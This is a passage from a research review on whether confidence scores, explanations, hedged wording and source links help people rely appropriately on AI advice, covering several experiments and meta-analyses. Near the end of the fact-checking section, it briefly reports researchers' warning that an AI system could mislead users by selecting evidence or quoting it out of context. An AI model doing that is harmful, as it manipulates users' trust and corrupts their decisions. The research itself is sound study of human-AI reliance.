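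Participants made their own prediction first, then chose between it and the model's. The first experiment had 72 participants in eight groups of nine. Half the participants saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was correct on similar people, such as 8 times out of 10. Half saw the model's prediction before choosing, and the rest chose without seeing it. The researchers also told half the participants that their model did not use marital status.

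The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence between 50 and 100 per cent, so participants saw many more low-confidence cases than usual. The model was therefore right on only 75 per cent of the sampled cases, compared with 84 per cent of ordinary cases. Participants' own predictions were right 65 per cent of the time.

People who did not see the confidence score switched to the model about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. People who saw the score switched much more often when it was above 80 per cent, even if they could not see the prediction. Below 80 per cent, the score made little difference. Showing the score therefore improved trust calibration, but it did not make final answers significantly more accurate.

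### Why better-placed trust did not raise accuracy

Zhang and colleagues think that the participants and the model failed on the same cases. When the model was sure, most participants had already given the same answer, so seeing the confidence score could help them correct few errors. When the model was unsure, participants were unsure too, and their answers were no better than the model's.

The table shows why this matters, using the example of a perfectly calibrated model and two imaginary people who are each right on 65 per cent of cases overall.

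| Model's confidence | Model is right | Person who finds the same cases hard is right | Person with different strengths is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 53% | 70% |
| 60–70% | 65% | 58% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 65% | 65% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 70% | 62% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 79% | 60% |

For the person who finds the same cases hard as the model does, using the score is no better than always following the model, which makes her right 75 per cent of the time. The person with different strengths can be right 79 per cent of the time if she uses her own answer when the model's confidence is below 70 per cent and the model's answer otherwise. Zhang's participants resembled the first person because they were less accurate than the model in every confidence band, and the gap was smallest where the model was least confident.

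Leaving marital status out of the model could have given participants an advantage, but it lowered the model's accuracy by only a point, so marital status added little useful information. The Epistemic Decisions Lab (2026) at Northwestern University has since proposed a more direct remedy called ILIV-SHAP, a feature attribution that highlights information likely to complement what the person already uses.

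### Nine people and a bar chart

In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues tested explanations by showing nine more people the model's prediction with a feature attribution, drawn as a bar chart in which each fact had a bar pointing towards a high or a low income. They compared these nine people with two groups from the first experiment, one that had seen only the same model's predictions and one that had also seen its confidence.

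People shown the bar chart switched to the model's prediction no more often than people shown the prediction alone, and they did not switch more often when the model was more likely to be right. People shown the confidence score switched more often than either of these groups. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups, and if anything it was lowest with the chart.

In principle, the chart also shows how confident the model is. If the bars for a high income and those for a low income nearly cancel out, the model is not confident. Zhang and colleagues suspect that people without training in machine learning check whether the longest bar makes sense instead of adding up the bars. In this task the longest bar was often for marital status, which is a sensible reason to predict a high income whether or not the model is confident.

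The comparison is weak evidence against explanations, though. The nine participants came later, so people were not randomly assigned to the aids, and the groups may have differed in other ways. The groups were also too small to reliably detect a modest benefit. Even if everyone had the same ability, the difference in accuracy between two groups of nine would have a standard error of about 3 points from luck on the 40 questions, so the experiment would usually miss a gain of 5 points. The evidence that confidence scores affect switching is stronger, because the effect appeared in the first experiment, where 36 people saw the score and 36 did not.

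### Adding an explanation to a confidence score

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test. In earlier experiments, such as Lai and Tan's with hotel reviews, the AI was more accurate than the people it advised and would have done better without them. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally good, so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

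Some participants judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative. Others answered 20 four-option reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. The AI was right on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the law-school questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowd workers, and about 100 in each group passed the screening. People who judged reviews earned 5 cents for each correct answer, plus a bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they could not do by copying the AI.

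Everyone with AI help saw the AI's answer and a confidence score, and some also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation highlighted either the words that most supported the AI's answer or the strongest words on both sides. An "adaptive" version highlighted both sides only when the AI's confidence was below its median of about 89 per cent. Some people saw phrases that one of the researchers had picked, to test whether better explanations would help. For the law-school questions, the explanation was an argument of one or two sentences, condensed from a preparation book or written by the researchers.

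On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. When they saw the AI's answer and confidence, they were right 89 per cent of the time, and when they also saw highlights for the AI's answer, 88 per cent. On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence did better than either people or the AI alone, and no explanation significantly improved on that.

The beer result is strong evidence that highlights did not help on that task. Scores varied by only 5 or 6 points around each group's average, and each group had about 100 people, so the effect of highlights plausibly lies between a loss of about 2.5 points and a gain of less than 1.

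People could already use the AI's confidence to see where it was likely to be wrong. The AI got one wrong among the 25 reviews with the highest confidence and seven wrong among the other 25. If someone accepted all the high-confidence answers and judged the rest herself, with the 82 per cent accuracy of people working alone, she would be right on 24 + 20.5 reviews out of 50. That is 89 per cent, the same accuracy the participants reached. The calculation assumes that people find the low-confidence reviews no harder than the others, but it shows how a confidence score can produce complementary performance when people and the AI fail on different cases.

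On beer reviews and law-school questions, explaining only the AI's answer led people to accept more of its advice, good and bad. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which left the average unchanged. The law-school explanations were especially likely to increase acceptance because the researchers had written a plausible argument for every wrong option.

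On book reviews, the same kind of explanation raised accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily spot these mistakes and so learned to be wary of the AI.

With adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less when it was unsure, as the researchers intended, but their final answers were no more accurate. Doubting an answer helps only if the person then finds a better one. Participants nevertheless liked the adaptive explanations that used the researcher's phrases. On beer reviews, 70 per cent of the people who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57 per cent of those who saw only the answer and confidence.

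### How the baseline changes the result

Bansal and colleagues compared explanations against a baseline of a prediction plus a confidence score, whereas most of the earlier experiments used a prediction alone. The choice of baseline can determine whether an explanation appears to work, as these invented results for one task illustrate.

| What people see | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 76% |
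| Prediction and explanation | 82% |
| Prediction and confidence | 84% |
| Prediction, confidence and explanation | 85% |

The explanation adds 6 points compared with showing the prediction alone, but 1 point compared with showing the prediction with confidence. The second gain is smaller because the explanation and the confidence score partly carry the same information. When a review has both strong positive and strong negative words highlighted, the model is also likely to be unsure, which people can already see from the score.

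The two aids could also strengthen each other. A low score might prompt someone to read an explanation they would otherwise skip, so the explanation would help more with the score than without it. Only an experiment with all four displays can show which of these happens, but Zhang and colleagues had no group with both aids, and Bansal and colleagues had no group with the prediction alone.

The right baseline depends on what a designer could show instead. Most models can produce a confidence score with almost no extra computation, so an explanation that takes time to read should improve on the score, as Bansal and colleagues argue. If the score is badly calibrated and nobody can correct it, the prediction alone is the fairer baseline. To measure how much the score itself helps, researchers need a separate comparison between a group that sees it and a group that doesn't.

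Explanations can show little benefit even over the prediction alone, so the tougher baseline is not the only reason for their weak results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when they also saw an explanation written by a language model, largely because they accepted more wrong predictions, and their accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer. When they then saw its explanation, they became more confident but no more accurate.

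### Four explanations and a misleading score

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, tested more types of explanation, again in addition to confidence scores. They asked 288 people to accept or reject eight loan applications. One group decided without AI. Another saw the AI's prediction, its confidence and a statement that the AI was about 83 per cent accurate on test data. Four further groups saw all of this and one type of explanation each: similar past applicants, a feature attribution, an if-then rule, or counterfactual versions of the application.

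In Cau and Spano's experiment, people agreed with the AI much more often when its confidence was high, and found those decisions easier. No type of explanation clearly improved accuracy. Feature attributions (p = 0.035) and counterfactuals (p = 0.015) came closest, but Cau and Spano had set a stricter threshold of 0.01 because they were testing several hypotheses. Their conclusion that counterfactuals raised accuracy therefore goes further than their planned test supports. In a later exploratory analysis, the apparent benefit of counterfactuals was larger when the AI was wrong, so they may be worth testing again.

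The confidence scores did not help people find the AI's errors, because on these eight loans the scores tended to be higher when the AI was wrong. The percentages below are averages of the results for individual loans.

| AI's confidence | Loans the AI got right | How often people agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| High (68–85) | 2 of 4 | 84% |
| Low (9–43) | 3 of 4 | 61% |

Participants accepted 79 per cent of the wrong predictions that came with high confidence and rejected 43 per cent of the correct ones that came with low confidence. They were right on about half of the eight loans, while the AI was right on five. Cau and Spano had included more AI errors than the stated accuracy implied, to study overreliance.

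The scores were also hard to interpret. Cau and Spano calculated them from a measure of the model's uncertainty and put them on a scale from 0 to 100. On a question with two possible answers, the model's predicted answer must have a probability of at least 50 per cent, so a score of 9 can't be the chance that it is right. A participant who read it that way would have had good reason to choose the opposite answer.

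Everyone who had the AI's help saw a confidence score, so people may have agreed more with high-confidence predictions partly because those applications looked more clear-cut. Zhang and colleagues could rule this out, because people who saw no scores judged the same kinds of cases and did not follow the model more when its confidence was high.

Participants' own accounts do not match this pattern of agreement very well. Cau and Spano asked participants who saw explanations to rank what had mattered most to their decisions. These participants put the loan details first, the explanation second, and the AI's prediction, confidence and accuracy last. They ranked this information above the explanation only on high-confidence loans. A designer who relied on the overall ranking would focus on explanations and might leave a misleading score on the screen.

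### People who enjoy thinking hard

Some people may be more willing than others to work through an explanation. Psychologists call the enjoyment of effortful thought "need for cognition" and measure it by asking people how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" describe them. Cau and Spano divided the participants in their loan task into two halves, one with higher need for cognition and one with lower. Among those who saw explanations, the two halves did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how hard they found the decisions.

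In *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, Cau and Spano (2025) reanalysed data from 242 people in the loan experiment and a similar one on job applicants. Everyone saw the AI's confidence, along with either a feature attribution for the case or a more general account of the model's rules. When the AI was right, high confidence nearly tripled the odds that people were right too, and feature attributions raised those odds by about half compared with the general accounts. The advantage of feature attributions was much the same at high and low confidence. These figures cover only correct predictions, so they can't show whether people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

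When the AI was wrong and unsure, people who disliked effortful thought seemed less likely to copy its mistake if they saw feature attributions rather than the general accounts, while people who enjoyed effortful thought seemed more likely to. Cau and Spano suggest that people who enjoy thinking study the explanation more closely and convince themselves of the wrong answer. If so, getting people to engage with an explanation would not be enough to prevent overreliance. But the finding rests on 133 decisions and only just reaches significance (p = 0.041), so it is too weak yet to justify tailoring displays to personality.

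### Six aids for choosing a meal

Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, compared explanations and confidence scores as separate additions to a prediction. They asked 108 people without medical expertise to choose the better of two meals for someone with type 2 diabetes. Each person answered 20 questions in three steps: alone, after seeing the AI's choice, and after seeing one of six aids. The aids were written reasons, a picture with the foods labelled, confidence levels, a request for the participant's own confidence ratings, questions to prompt reflection, and a chart of past performance. Eighteen people tested each aid.

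Chen and colleagues' counts across all groups show that participants were poor at telling good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's choice of meal in 94 of the 203 cases (46 per cent) where they had been right and the AI wrong, and in 200 of the 481 cases (42 per cent) where they had been wrong and the AI right. Their accuracy rose from 65 to 68 per cent, but the AI was right on 78 per cent of the questions.

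Confidence levels made people significantly more accurate (p = 0.004), and people relied on the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. One of the two explanations also raised accuracy (p = 0.018), but it is unclear which, because it was the labelled picture according to the results section and the written reasons according to the abstract and discussion. Neither explanation significantly changed how well people's reliance matched the AI's correctness.

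This is the most favourable result for confidence scores among these experiments, but it does not show that they work better than explanations. Chen and colleagues tested whether each group improved over its own earlier answers. One group's improvement can be statistically significant and another's not, even when the difference between the groups is small enough to be due to chance. No group answered the questions again without a new aid, so some of the improvement could come from looking at the meals again.

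The confidence display may also have given participants a hint that no real system could provide. Beside the AI's confidence, it showed an estimate of the participant's own chance of being right. A language model produced this estimate from the participant's earlier choices, but the model's instructions also included the correct answer to the current question.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) analysed how people answered questions together with AI partners and found a result in favour of explanations. The AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but explanations that cited specific evidence from the question raised appropriate switching by 12 per cent. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, because people can check the cited evidence against the question.

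### Uncertainty about the explanation itself

An explanation can also be uncertain. Bansal and colleagues chose the highlighted words with LIME, a method that removes words from a review at random, records how the model's prediction changes, and estimates each word's weight from the results. The weights can change if LIME is run again with different random removals. Ordinary highlighting doesn't show which weights are stable, but a display could put an interval around each one.

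The if-then rules in Cau and Spano's loan experiment did come with measures of this kind. Suppose the rule is that the AI rejects applicants with a poor credit history and a low income. Its precision is the share of applicants fitting the rule whom the AI would reject, and its coverage is the share of all applicants who fit it. The researchers looked for rules with a precision of at least 95 per cent and displayed both figures.

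A rule's precision is easy to mistake for confidence in the decision. A precision of 95 per cent means the rule describes the AI well, but the AI could still be wrong to reject most of the applicants the rule covers. Twelve participants called the rules useful and easy to understand, and another twelve said they were hard to understand or lacked reasoning. Participants who saw the rules were not significantly more accurate.

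Designers can also combine the two aids by explaining why a model's prediction is uncertain. In an experiment on advice from a language model, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the model's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict and no explanation. People's average confidence in their decisions was almost the same in the three groups, at 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale, and their self-reported reliance did not differ either. They were more confident when the model's certainty was high, so they did notice it.

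### The main experiments side by side

The table covers the experiments with numerical confidence scores and conventional explanations. "Not isolated" means that no group had the AI's prediction without a score.

| Study | Task | Sample | Baseline | Effect of confidence scores | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Predicting income | 72, then 9 more | Prediction alone | Reliance: more switching when the AI was above 80% confident. Accuracy: no significant change | Reliance: no significant change. Accuracy: no significant change |
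| Bansal and colleagues | Beer reviews, book reviews, law-school questions | About 100 per group | Prediction and confidence | Not isolated | Reliance: more acceptance of right and wrong advice on two of three tasks. Accuracy: no significant change |
| Cau and Spano, loan experiment | Loan applications | 288 | Prediction, confidence and stated accuracy; also no AI | Not isolated. Reliance: higher on high-confidence loans | Reliance: no clear overall effect. Accuracy: no type passed the planned threshold |
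| Cau and Spano, reanalysis | Loan and job applications | 242 | General account of the model, with confidence | Not isolated. Accuracy: higher at high confidence when the AI was right | Feature attributions. Reliance on wrong, unsure advice: varied with need for cognition. Accuracy: higher when the AI was right |
| Chen and colleagues | Meals for diabetes | 108, 18 per aid | The same people's earlier answers | Reliance: better matched to the AI's correctness. Accuracy: rose | Reliance: no significant change. Accuracy: rose with one of two types |

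## Experiments with language models: reasons, sources and stated doubt

In most of the experiments so far, researchers decided whether to show an explanation with a prediction. A language model rarely gives a prediction without one. If someone asks whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, it will usually answer and then add a paragraph of supporting detail. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, think this is probably because developers train models on people's preferences between answers, and people prefer longer ones.

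Such a paragraph gives reasons to believe the answer but may not describe how the model produced it. Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore judges explanations on three separate qualities. A faithful explanation matches what the model did, a plausible one seems coherent to people, and a useful one helps them reach a goal, such as a more accurate decision. Training on people's preferences rewards plausible explanations but does not necessarily make them more faithful or useful.

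Uncertainty can also take several forms. A language model gives a probability to each word it might write next, so on a multiple-choice question, the probability of the chosen letter works as a confidence score. Chat products don't usually display it. A designer can instead prompt the model to include its uncertainty in the answer, in words or as a percentage, but *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that confidence stated this way is too high. A third method is to ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Some users already do a rough version of this. A participant in one of Kim and colleagues' studies trusted ChatGPT less because its answers to simple questions kept changing.

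### The gap between the model's confidence and the reader's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how closely people's confidence in a model's answers matches the model's internal confidence when they read only its prose. Each of 301 participants saw a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50 to 63 per cent of them.

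The first 122 participants read explanations as the models normally write them. On the exam questions, they greatly overestimated how often the models were right. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which the researchers measured with a standard score:

discrimination = Pr(a right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a wrong one)

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

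| Model | The model's own probabilities | People who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but little of it reached the reader. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Training on people's preferences may favour convincing explanations. Or, once a model has written that the answer is B, text supporting B is the most likely to follow.

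In a second experiment, with the other 179 people, the researchers prompted the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their real confidence, and to give a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. Participants' confidence closely followed the wording, but it also rose with length. Longer explanations did not help participants find errors. Participants' discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

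Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They used only the existing ratings where the two happened to match, for example where "I am not sure" introduced an answer to which the model gave a low probability. For all three models, people's confidence in these ratings was better calibrated than with the default explanations, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The selection is a reasonable substitute for a new trial because the researchers had balanced the wordings across questions. It may even understate the benefit, since the participants had also seen many hedges that did not reflect the model's confidence.

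However, the better-matched wording did not lead to better answers. Participants also chose their own answers to the exam questions. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51 per cent of the time and the model 52 per cent. Across both exam models, when people overruled the AI, they were right on 33 per cent of the questions and the AI on 39 per cent. Matched wording helped them recognise doubtful answers, but they could only guess at alternatives. The wording would be more useful to someone who could look up the doubtful answers.

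### How to word the doubt

*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer depending on the phrase that introduced it.

| Phrase before the answer | People who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

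People relied on an answer with no stated confidence ("I would answer it's") about as often as on one introduced by "fairly sure", so a model that leaves out its doubts can appear fairly confident. The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be due to chance. Steyvers and colleagues also note that the trivia task was simulated and used no real model output.

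Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, ran a larger, preregistered experiment in which 404 people answered medical questions. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but…", made people agree less with wrong answers and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's not clear, but…", had no statistically significant effect. A blog post summarising the result, tianpan.co's *Confidence Strings, Not Scores* (2026), concludes that the grammatical person matters, but the difference between the two kinds of hedge may be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that a plain hedge can reduce overreliance than that the hedge must be in the first person.

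In a 2025 study, Xu, Song and Lee compared low, medium and high levels of stated uncertainty. The medium level did best on every measure, whether the AI was accurate or not. This result may help designers choose a tone, but if a model writes "I'm fairly sure" before every answer, readers can't use the phrase to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the study by Steyvers and colleagues, participants improved when the wording varied with the model's confidence.

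Long answers also raise the problem of where to state doubt, since one hedge at the top of a page doesn't show which sentence needs checking. *U-Lens* (2026) treats dealing with uncertainty as a continuing process in which the reader has to find the uncertain parts, judge them and decide what to do. But more detailed marking can have unwanted effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested marks on single words, on the relations stated in an answer and on the answer as a whole. Marks on single words made people agree with the AI more, while the other two kinds made people less confident in their own final answers. People who saw marks on relations also clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They seem to have relied on the AI's account of its own uncertainty instead of checking independently.

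### Reasons and links

Kim and colleagues' 2025 paper starts with a study of how people judge a chatbot's answers. In June 2024, 16 people used ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, to answer three questions each while thinking aloud. When ChatGPT's first answer was right, their final answer agreed with it in 33 of 34 cases. When it was wrong, they still agreed in 9 of 13. The researchers then suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation, and had participants try the questions again. Participants gave the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

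Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, participants answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT was wrong, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. One participant accepted ChatGPT's calculation about a Go board until the sources showed that it had used the wrong board size.

The researchers then tested explanations and sources in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, using responses that the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. The source links came from Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and participants received no feedback.

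| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Links to sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 77% |

The first row looks odd because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong, so the AI's wrong answers often sounded more plausible than its right ones. Explanations raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. The increase for wrong answers could by itself be due to chance, though many earlier experiments also found an increase. Links raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so they helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

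Some explanations also revealed the error. On the question about Brazil, the AI answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live there, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People still agreed with these wrong answers 70 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent when the explanation was consistent. However, the contradictions occurred on only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons.

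Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When the AI was wrong, people who clicked were right 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for people who had links but did not click and about 20 per cent for people who had no links. Those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, so the links may explain only part of the difference. The links in the experiment were also real and relevant, whereas Kim and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which AI search engines often gave inaccurate sources. Such links could make a wrong answer look well supported.

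### Explaining where the doubt comes from

A statement such as "I'm not sure" doesn't show the reader what to check. Sun and colleagues developed CLUE, a four-step method that combines the two aids by explaining in words why a model is uncertain. They designed it for fact-checking, where a model takes a claim and two documents and predicts whether the documents support the claim, refute it or do neither.

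1. Measure the uncertainty. The model gives a probability to each of the three verdicts, and CLUE calculates their entropy, which is low when one verdict dominates and high when the probabilities are nearly equal:

   uncertainty = −Σ P(verdict) × log P(verdict)

CLUE first measures a model's uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities it gives to three possible verdicts on a claim. Probabilities of 90, 5 and 5 per cent give 0.39, while probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent give 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10. CLUE then looks for phrases that the model connected. As a language model processes a text, it calculates attention weights, which set how much each word influences its reading of the others. CLUE takes these weights from the part of the model's final layer that most affects the verdict. It uses them to pair phrases in the claim with phrases in each document, and phrases in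 one document with phrases in the other. A second language model, GPT-4o in the main tests, decides whether the phrases in each pair agree, disagree or are unrelated. The first model then receives the three pairs with the highest weights and describes how they affect its certainty. In one version, CLUE only adds the pairs to the prompt. In the other, it also reduces the model's attention to all other words while the model writes the explanation.

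Sun and colleagues tested CLUE mainly on three mid-sized models from 2024: Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 2 9B and OLMo 2 13B. To measure faithfulness, they inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the texts and recorded how much the uncertainty changed. A faithful explanation should mention an inserted word more often when it changed the uncertainty a lot. With Qwen and claims from fact-checking websites, the correlation between mention and effect was −0.08 for an ordinary prompt, 0.09 for the first version of CLUE and 0.10 for the second. CLUE was therefore more faithful than the ordinary prompt, but the correlation was still weak (1 would be perfect).

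In the human evaluation, 12 people ranked explanations of 40 claims, comparing one from the ordinary prompt with one from each of the two versions of CLUE. An explanation from CLUE came first for helpfulness 73 per cent of the time, for avoiding redundancy 76 per cent and for overall quality 68 per cent. Because two of the three explanations came from CLUE, random rankings would have put one of them first about 67 per cent of the time. CLUE's advantage is modest on most criteria and close to zero on overall quality, although Sun and colleagues describe a consistent preference for it. The raters often disagreed with each other, and they only judged the texts, so the evaluation measured plausibility and not whether the explanations helped anyone make better decisions.

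### Fact-checking with the evidence on the screen

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on decisions in an experiment that is also the last study in Sun's thesis. In a trial run with five people, they first asked whether each claim was true or false, but participants mostly read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers therefore asked participants instead to imagine that they were about to publish an assessment of the claim, and to decide within five minutes whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

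In the main experiment, 208 crowd workers each judged eight claims from professional fact-checking websites. Qwen2.5-14B had labelled each claim true or false. The researchers selected claims so that the model's verdict was right on half of them and its certainty was above 50 per cent on half. About 70 people saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, written with CLUE and lightly edited. Another 69 saw explanations of its verdict, and 69 saw only a sentence that repeated the verdict and the certainty score. Everyone could open the two documents on the same screen, but could not see the names of their sources.

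| Share of claims on which people used the AI's verdict | Uncertainty explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| AI wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| AI certainty high | 58% | 66% | 64% |
| AI certainty low | 46% | 50% | 44% |

People in all three groups used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and relied on the AI more when its certainty was high. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Warren and colleagues had expected explanations of uncertainty to reduce overreliance. People who saw them used the fewest wrong verdicts but also the fewest right ones, and both differences could be due to chance. These explanations also didn't make people respond more strongly to the AI's certainty. The gap in reliance between high and low certainty was 12 points in this group and 21 points in the group with no explanation,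 though this difference could also be due to chance.

One of the claims, that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build, suggests why the explanations may not have helped. The AI judged this claim false with 31 per cent certainty. One document had a headline stating that a professor did not say a windmill will "never generate" the energy invested in it. The uncertainty explanation listed the headline as contradicting the claim, which raised the AI's certainty, but also listed the words "never generate" from the same headline as agreeing with the claim, which lowered the certainty. This may accurately describe how the model processed the words, but it presents a misreading as a conflict in the evidence. The verdict explanation instead quoted the documents' statement that a windmill on a good site could repay the energy invested in it in three years or less. One participant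 who saw uncertainty explanations found some of them "very contradictory and confused".

The certainty scores had the same problem as those in Cau and Spano's loan experiment. With only two possible verdicts, a score of 31 per cent can't be the chance that the AI is right. Clearer scores might have made the explanations of them easier to follow.

Participants said they used the documents in 68 per cent of their decisions, more than any other information. They named the AI's explanation in 52 per cent and its certainty in 31 per cent. Only three people never opened a document. In the group with no explanation, 83 per cent opened every document, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the other two groups. Explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading without making decisions noticeably better or worse.

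Warren and colleagues conclude that access to evidence allowed people to evaluate the AI's output successfully, whichever explanation they saw. This is plausible and fits the argument that explanations help when people can use them to check an answer. But every participant had the documents, so we can't tell from the experiment how people would have done without them. The low rate of overreliance may also come from the option to do more research, which let people reject a verdict without knowing what was wrong with it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment had to commit to an answer.

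The studies differed more clearly in how many people looked at the evidence. Most of Kim and colleagues' participants never opened a link, while nearly all of Warren and colleagues' participants opened documents that appeared in the same window. The tasks also differed, but the contrast matches Vasconcelos and colleagues' finding that people in maze tasks checked the AI more when checking took less effort.

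People also judged the evidence by its appearance. Since they couldn't see who had published a document, some tried to infer the publisher from the format and language, and several treated statistics as a sign of a respectable source. The researchers warn that an AI system could exploit this by selecting evidence or quoting it out of context, especially when the documents are too long to read in full.

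### What a more accurate model would change

The models named in these experiments all date from 2024 or earlier, including the one in Warren and colleagues' 2026 study. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which changes the value of each aid even if people respond to it in the same way. The table applies the agreement rates from Kim and colleagues' 2025 experiment to an AI that is right more often. Only the first column of results reflects the experiment itself.

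| What comes with the AI's answer | User's accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | If it is right 75% of the time | If it is right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 63.0% | 75.2% |
| Links to sources | 52.6% | 63.0% | 71.3% |
| Explanation and links | 51.5% | 65.7% | 77.1% |

Links alone give the best results when the AI is wrong half the time, because they are the most effective at stopping people from accepting errors. Once the AI is right more than about 57 per cent of the time, explanations and links together work better than links alone, because rejecting right answers then does more harm. The combination is better than an explanation alone at every level of accuracy.

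These projections assume that people would treat a reliable AI as they treated this one. But someone who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep opening the sources. The remaining mistakes may also be harder to notice than a contradiction such as stating that Brazil has half of South America's population and then concluding that it has more than two thirds.

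## Meta-analyses: the average effect across studies

Most of the experiments described so far were too small to detect a modest benefit. If people's scores vary by about 10 percentage points around the average, researchers need roughly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain, but they have often recruited 50 to 100. A meta-analysis averages the results of many such experiments and gives more weight to the more precise ones.

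Researchers combine scores from different tasks using the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores). With a standard deviation of 10 points, a difference of 0.5 means a gap of 5 points. Heterogeneity is variation between studies beyond what chance would produce, which suggests that the true effect differs between studies. Its usual measure, I², is the percentage of the variation in results that chance can't explain.

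### What an explanation adds on average

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 27 articles on tasks where each answer is right or wrong. People who saw an AI's predictions with explanations (explainable AI, or XAI) scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people with no support (95 per cent interval 0.28 to 0.76), but only 0.09 higher than people who saw the predictions alone (0.01 to 0.16). If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, predictions with explanations would add about 5 points over no support, and explanations would add about 1 point over predictions alone, so most of the benefit comes from the prediction.

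*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had found similar averages across nine articles.

| Explanations compared with | Schemmer and colleagues, 9 articles | Haag, 27 articles |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI-only support | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

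Schemmer and colleagues had only 999 participants for the comparison with AI-only support, too few to distinguish an effect of 0.07 from zero. Haag had about 7,700. Because the two analyses share some articles, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they shared none.

The effects also vary a lot between studies. Schemmer and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new study would probably fall. For explanations compared with AI-only support, it ran from −0.59 to 0.74. Adding an explanation could plausibly lower accuracy by 6 points or raise it by 7.

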